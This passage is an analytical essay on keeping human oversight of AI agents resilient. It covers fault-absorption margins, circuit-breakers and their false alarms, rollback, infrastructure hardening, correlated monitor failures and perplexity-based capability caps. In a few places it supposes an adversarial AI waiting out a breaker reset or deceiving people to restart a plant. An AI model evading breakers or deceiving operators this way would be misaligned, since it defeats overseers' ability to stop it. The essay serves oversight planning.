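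Longer gaps between shocks aren't safer in every system. Meyer and colleagues found that when several variables interact, lengthening the time between equal shocks can itself trigger a change of regime. So an oversight team shouldn't assume that it can handle a monthly shock just because it has handled the same shock every week.

### Stopping a fault before anyone decides

Speed also matters when a fault grows while people are still deciding what to do. If nobody in the office corrects anything for the first τ hours, the largest shock it can absorb is

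(c/a)·e^(−aτ).

With c = 20 and a = 0.1, the reviewers can absorb 200 faults if they start at once, 121 if they start after five hours and 60 if they start after twelve. If faults spread ten times as fast, they can absorb only 20 if they start at once and seven if they start after an hour. Starting sooner therefore increases ecological resilience, unlike responding more strongly to faults already being handled.

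Some incidents could unfold faster than any human could decide how to respond. For accidental ones, such as a chain reaction among agents, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions prepared in advance and designed to be reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, power grids disconnect equipment when the frequency drifts, and nuclear reactors have rapid shutdown systems. A company could limit how many decisions its agents make per minute, or have a switch that cuts them all off when errors rise sharply.

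These devices suit accidents because the trouble usually stops once the systems can no longer affect one another. But an AI system working against its overseers might wait for the reset. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends that, in adversarial incidents, officials authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He also wants circuit-breakers to fail safe, so that a broken one disconnects the AI. However, anyone able to break one could then cut off the AI, which matters if a hospital or power grid depends on it.

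False alarms are the main drawback of an automatic breaker. Suppose a monitor checks the office's agents every minute and wrongly trips the breaker once in 10,000 checks. It would stop work needlessly about 53 times a year. If there were one real emergency a year, fewer than 2% of the stops would be justified, and staff would probably learn to reset the breaker without looking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes something similar in hospitals, where a tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure, because a false alarm would do too much harm. Automatic breakers make most sense where a stop is local, does little harm and is easy to reverse.

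Rollback restores the office's records from a clean copy, which removes all the faults in them at once, so it could bring the office back from beyond the edge. But it also discards the good work done since that copy. If the office makes one copy a day, that is half a day's work on average, and more if the latest copies already contain the fault. Someone also has to find the cause first, or the agents will start making the same errors in the restored records.

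### Moving the edge

None of this helps much against a single shock that exceeds the margin and does its damage before any automatic stop can act. The best argument for a wider margin is that some shocks will be like this and nobody can predict all of them.

Gruetzemacher argues that hardening lets people rely on physical and mathematical limits that a superintelligent system can't get around, so they don't need to outwit it. In one of his examples, every large power plant would have a physical off switch that no cyberattack could bypass, and two people would have to authenticate themselves in person to restart the plant. An AI system would then have to persuade or deceive people, which is less certain to work than a purely technical attack. He adds that this uncertainty might deter a system from trying, though that assumes the system weighs its chances and isn't already desperate to act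 before its developer replaces it.

He also wants governments to protect supplies of food, medicine and power so that people can survive drastic containment. Under his rule, a given level of containment is justified once an incident threatens about as much damage as the containment would cause, so preparation can allow an earlier response. Suppose cutting off a region's networks would cost $20 billion, and an incident's expected damage doubles every day. If better backups reduced the cost of the shutdown to $5 billion, officials following this rule could act two days sooner.

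The paper gives no estimate of how much these measures would reduce the risk. Gruetzemacher calls them politically tractable, unlike slowing AI development. That seems more plausible for an off switch than for emergency food for a whole country, and he concedes that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe. He also says it is unclear which organisation could manage the hardening programme, and that many of its measures would have limited effect unless countries adopted them worldwide.

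Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reach a similar priority from different premises. They expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capability. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on aligning every model or keeping it from people who would misuse it. They favour a broad range of defences in which resilience, "the most neglected component today", becomes central.

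If they are right about availability, this is a strong reason to prefer a wider margin to limits on capability, since a limit that binds a few companies doesn't protect anyone from models that other people run. However, they use "resilience" more broadly than ecologists do, to include society's general ability to cope. Their claim that resilience is neglected comes from an announcement of their research programme, which doesn't compare spending on different defences. Even if resilience is neglected, some ways of improving it may achieve little for the money.

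Spare capacity is expensive because most of it is idle most of the time, and companies tend to fill it with more work. With ten new faults an hour, k = 2.1 and c = 20, the office has a margin of 95 faults. If the company doubled the number of reviewers and then tripled the agents' workload because there seemed to be room, 30 new faults would arrive every hour and the margin would fall to 85. The company would pay twice as much in reviewers' wages for less protection. Extra reviewers widen the margin only if managers agree not to fill their time with routine work. Reviewers could spend the quiet hours on tasks they can stop at once, such as practising the manual fallback.

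Adding safeguards also helps less than it seems to if they fail together. Suppose two monitors each miss a dangerous action 1% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss one action in 10,000. If half of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as a blind spot in the AI model they both run on, both miss about one in 200, fifty times as many. Replacing one monitor with a simpler method that works differently could therefore be better than improving both, even if the simpler method misses more on its own.

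### Keeping away from the edge

Limiting deployment can widen the margin considerably when a team is near its capacity. With 18 new faults an hour, the office had a margin of 11. Giving the agents a third less work would cut the inflow to 12 an hour, which would lower the normal backlog from 9 to 6 and move the edge from 20 to 80, so the margin would grow to 74. To get the same margin without reducing the agents' work, the company would have to increase its reviewing capacity by almost a third. The drawback of the limit is that the agents get less done.

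On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit of this kind for the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would move over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. A limit that moves only when safeguards improve would still stop a company whose safeguards didn't, so Downes's short comment, also titled *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), is too quick to call the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But this depends on who judges the safeguards, and OpenAI's essay names no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

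OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Developers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's unpublished code was about 0.99, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss fell to about 0.76. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not cross an agreed limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

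Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, and he published Anthropic's loss figures in return. But he points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. The Rupture Brief gives his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. If developers limited only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so their figures aren't comparable.

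How much a cap would slow progress is uncertain, but Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an estimate based on reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with equally good pretraining, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of all downloadable reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It would give overseers more time to prepare but would not keep AI at a fixed distance from the edge. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements alongside loss, which it would need given the objections from Kaplan and Ivanov.

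A company that stops alone also puts itself at a disadvantage. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". An agreement would spread the burden across companies, but only if each could check that the others were complying. Kaplan suggests having outside evaluators work inside the companies.

### Dividing a budget

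Suppose the office's reviewers start with a weak response (k = 0.3) and a capacity of 20 faults an hour. The company can afford an alarm that raises k to 2.1, enough extra reviewers to raise capacity to 30, or half of each improvement. Every uncorrected fault costs $20 an hour, and crossing the edge would cost $5 million.

In one future, ten faults appear together on each of 250 days a year. In another, there is a 10% chance each year of a single large shock of anywhere from 100 to 400 faults. The table shows what each purchase would save per year, excluding the cost of clearing up after a large shock that the office survives.

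| Purchase | If shocks are small and frequent | If they are large and rare |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | $225,000 | $0 |
| Reviewers only | $0 | $167,000 |
| Half of each | $205,000 | $83,000 |

A manager who knows that shocks will be small and frequent should buy the alarm, and one who knows that they will be large and rare should hire the reviewers. Splitting the money is better for a manager who has no idea which to expect. The split saves at least $83,000 in either case, whereas spending everything on the alarm or on the reviewers could save nothing. If both cases are equally likely, the split also saves the most on average, about $144,000, because the first improvements in response strength bring most of the benefit. Half an alarm raises k to 1.2 and prevents 91% of the losses that a full one would.

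With even odds, hiring reviewers alone becomes the best choice once crossing the edge costs more than about $12 million. A real loss of control could cost far more. That favours spending most of the money on margin, after the organisation has paid for enough speed to recover between the shocks it already sees.

Spending too little on recovery speed is also easier to correct than spending too little on margin. A company will see slow recoveries every week and can buy a better alarm next year, but it may learn that its margin is too small only when its oversight fails to recover. Until it has tested how large a shock its oversight can absorb, it would be wise to deploy fewer agents than its reviewers seem able to handle, since it can add more later.
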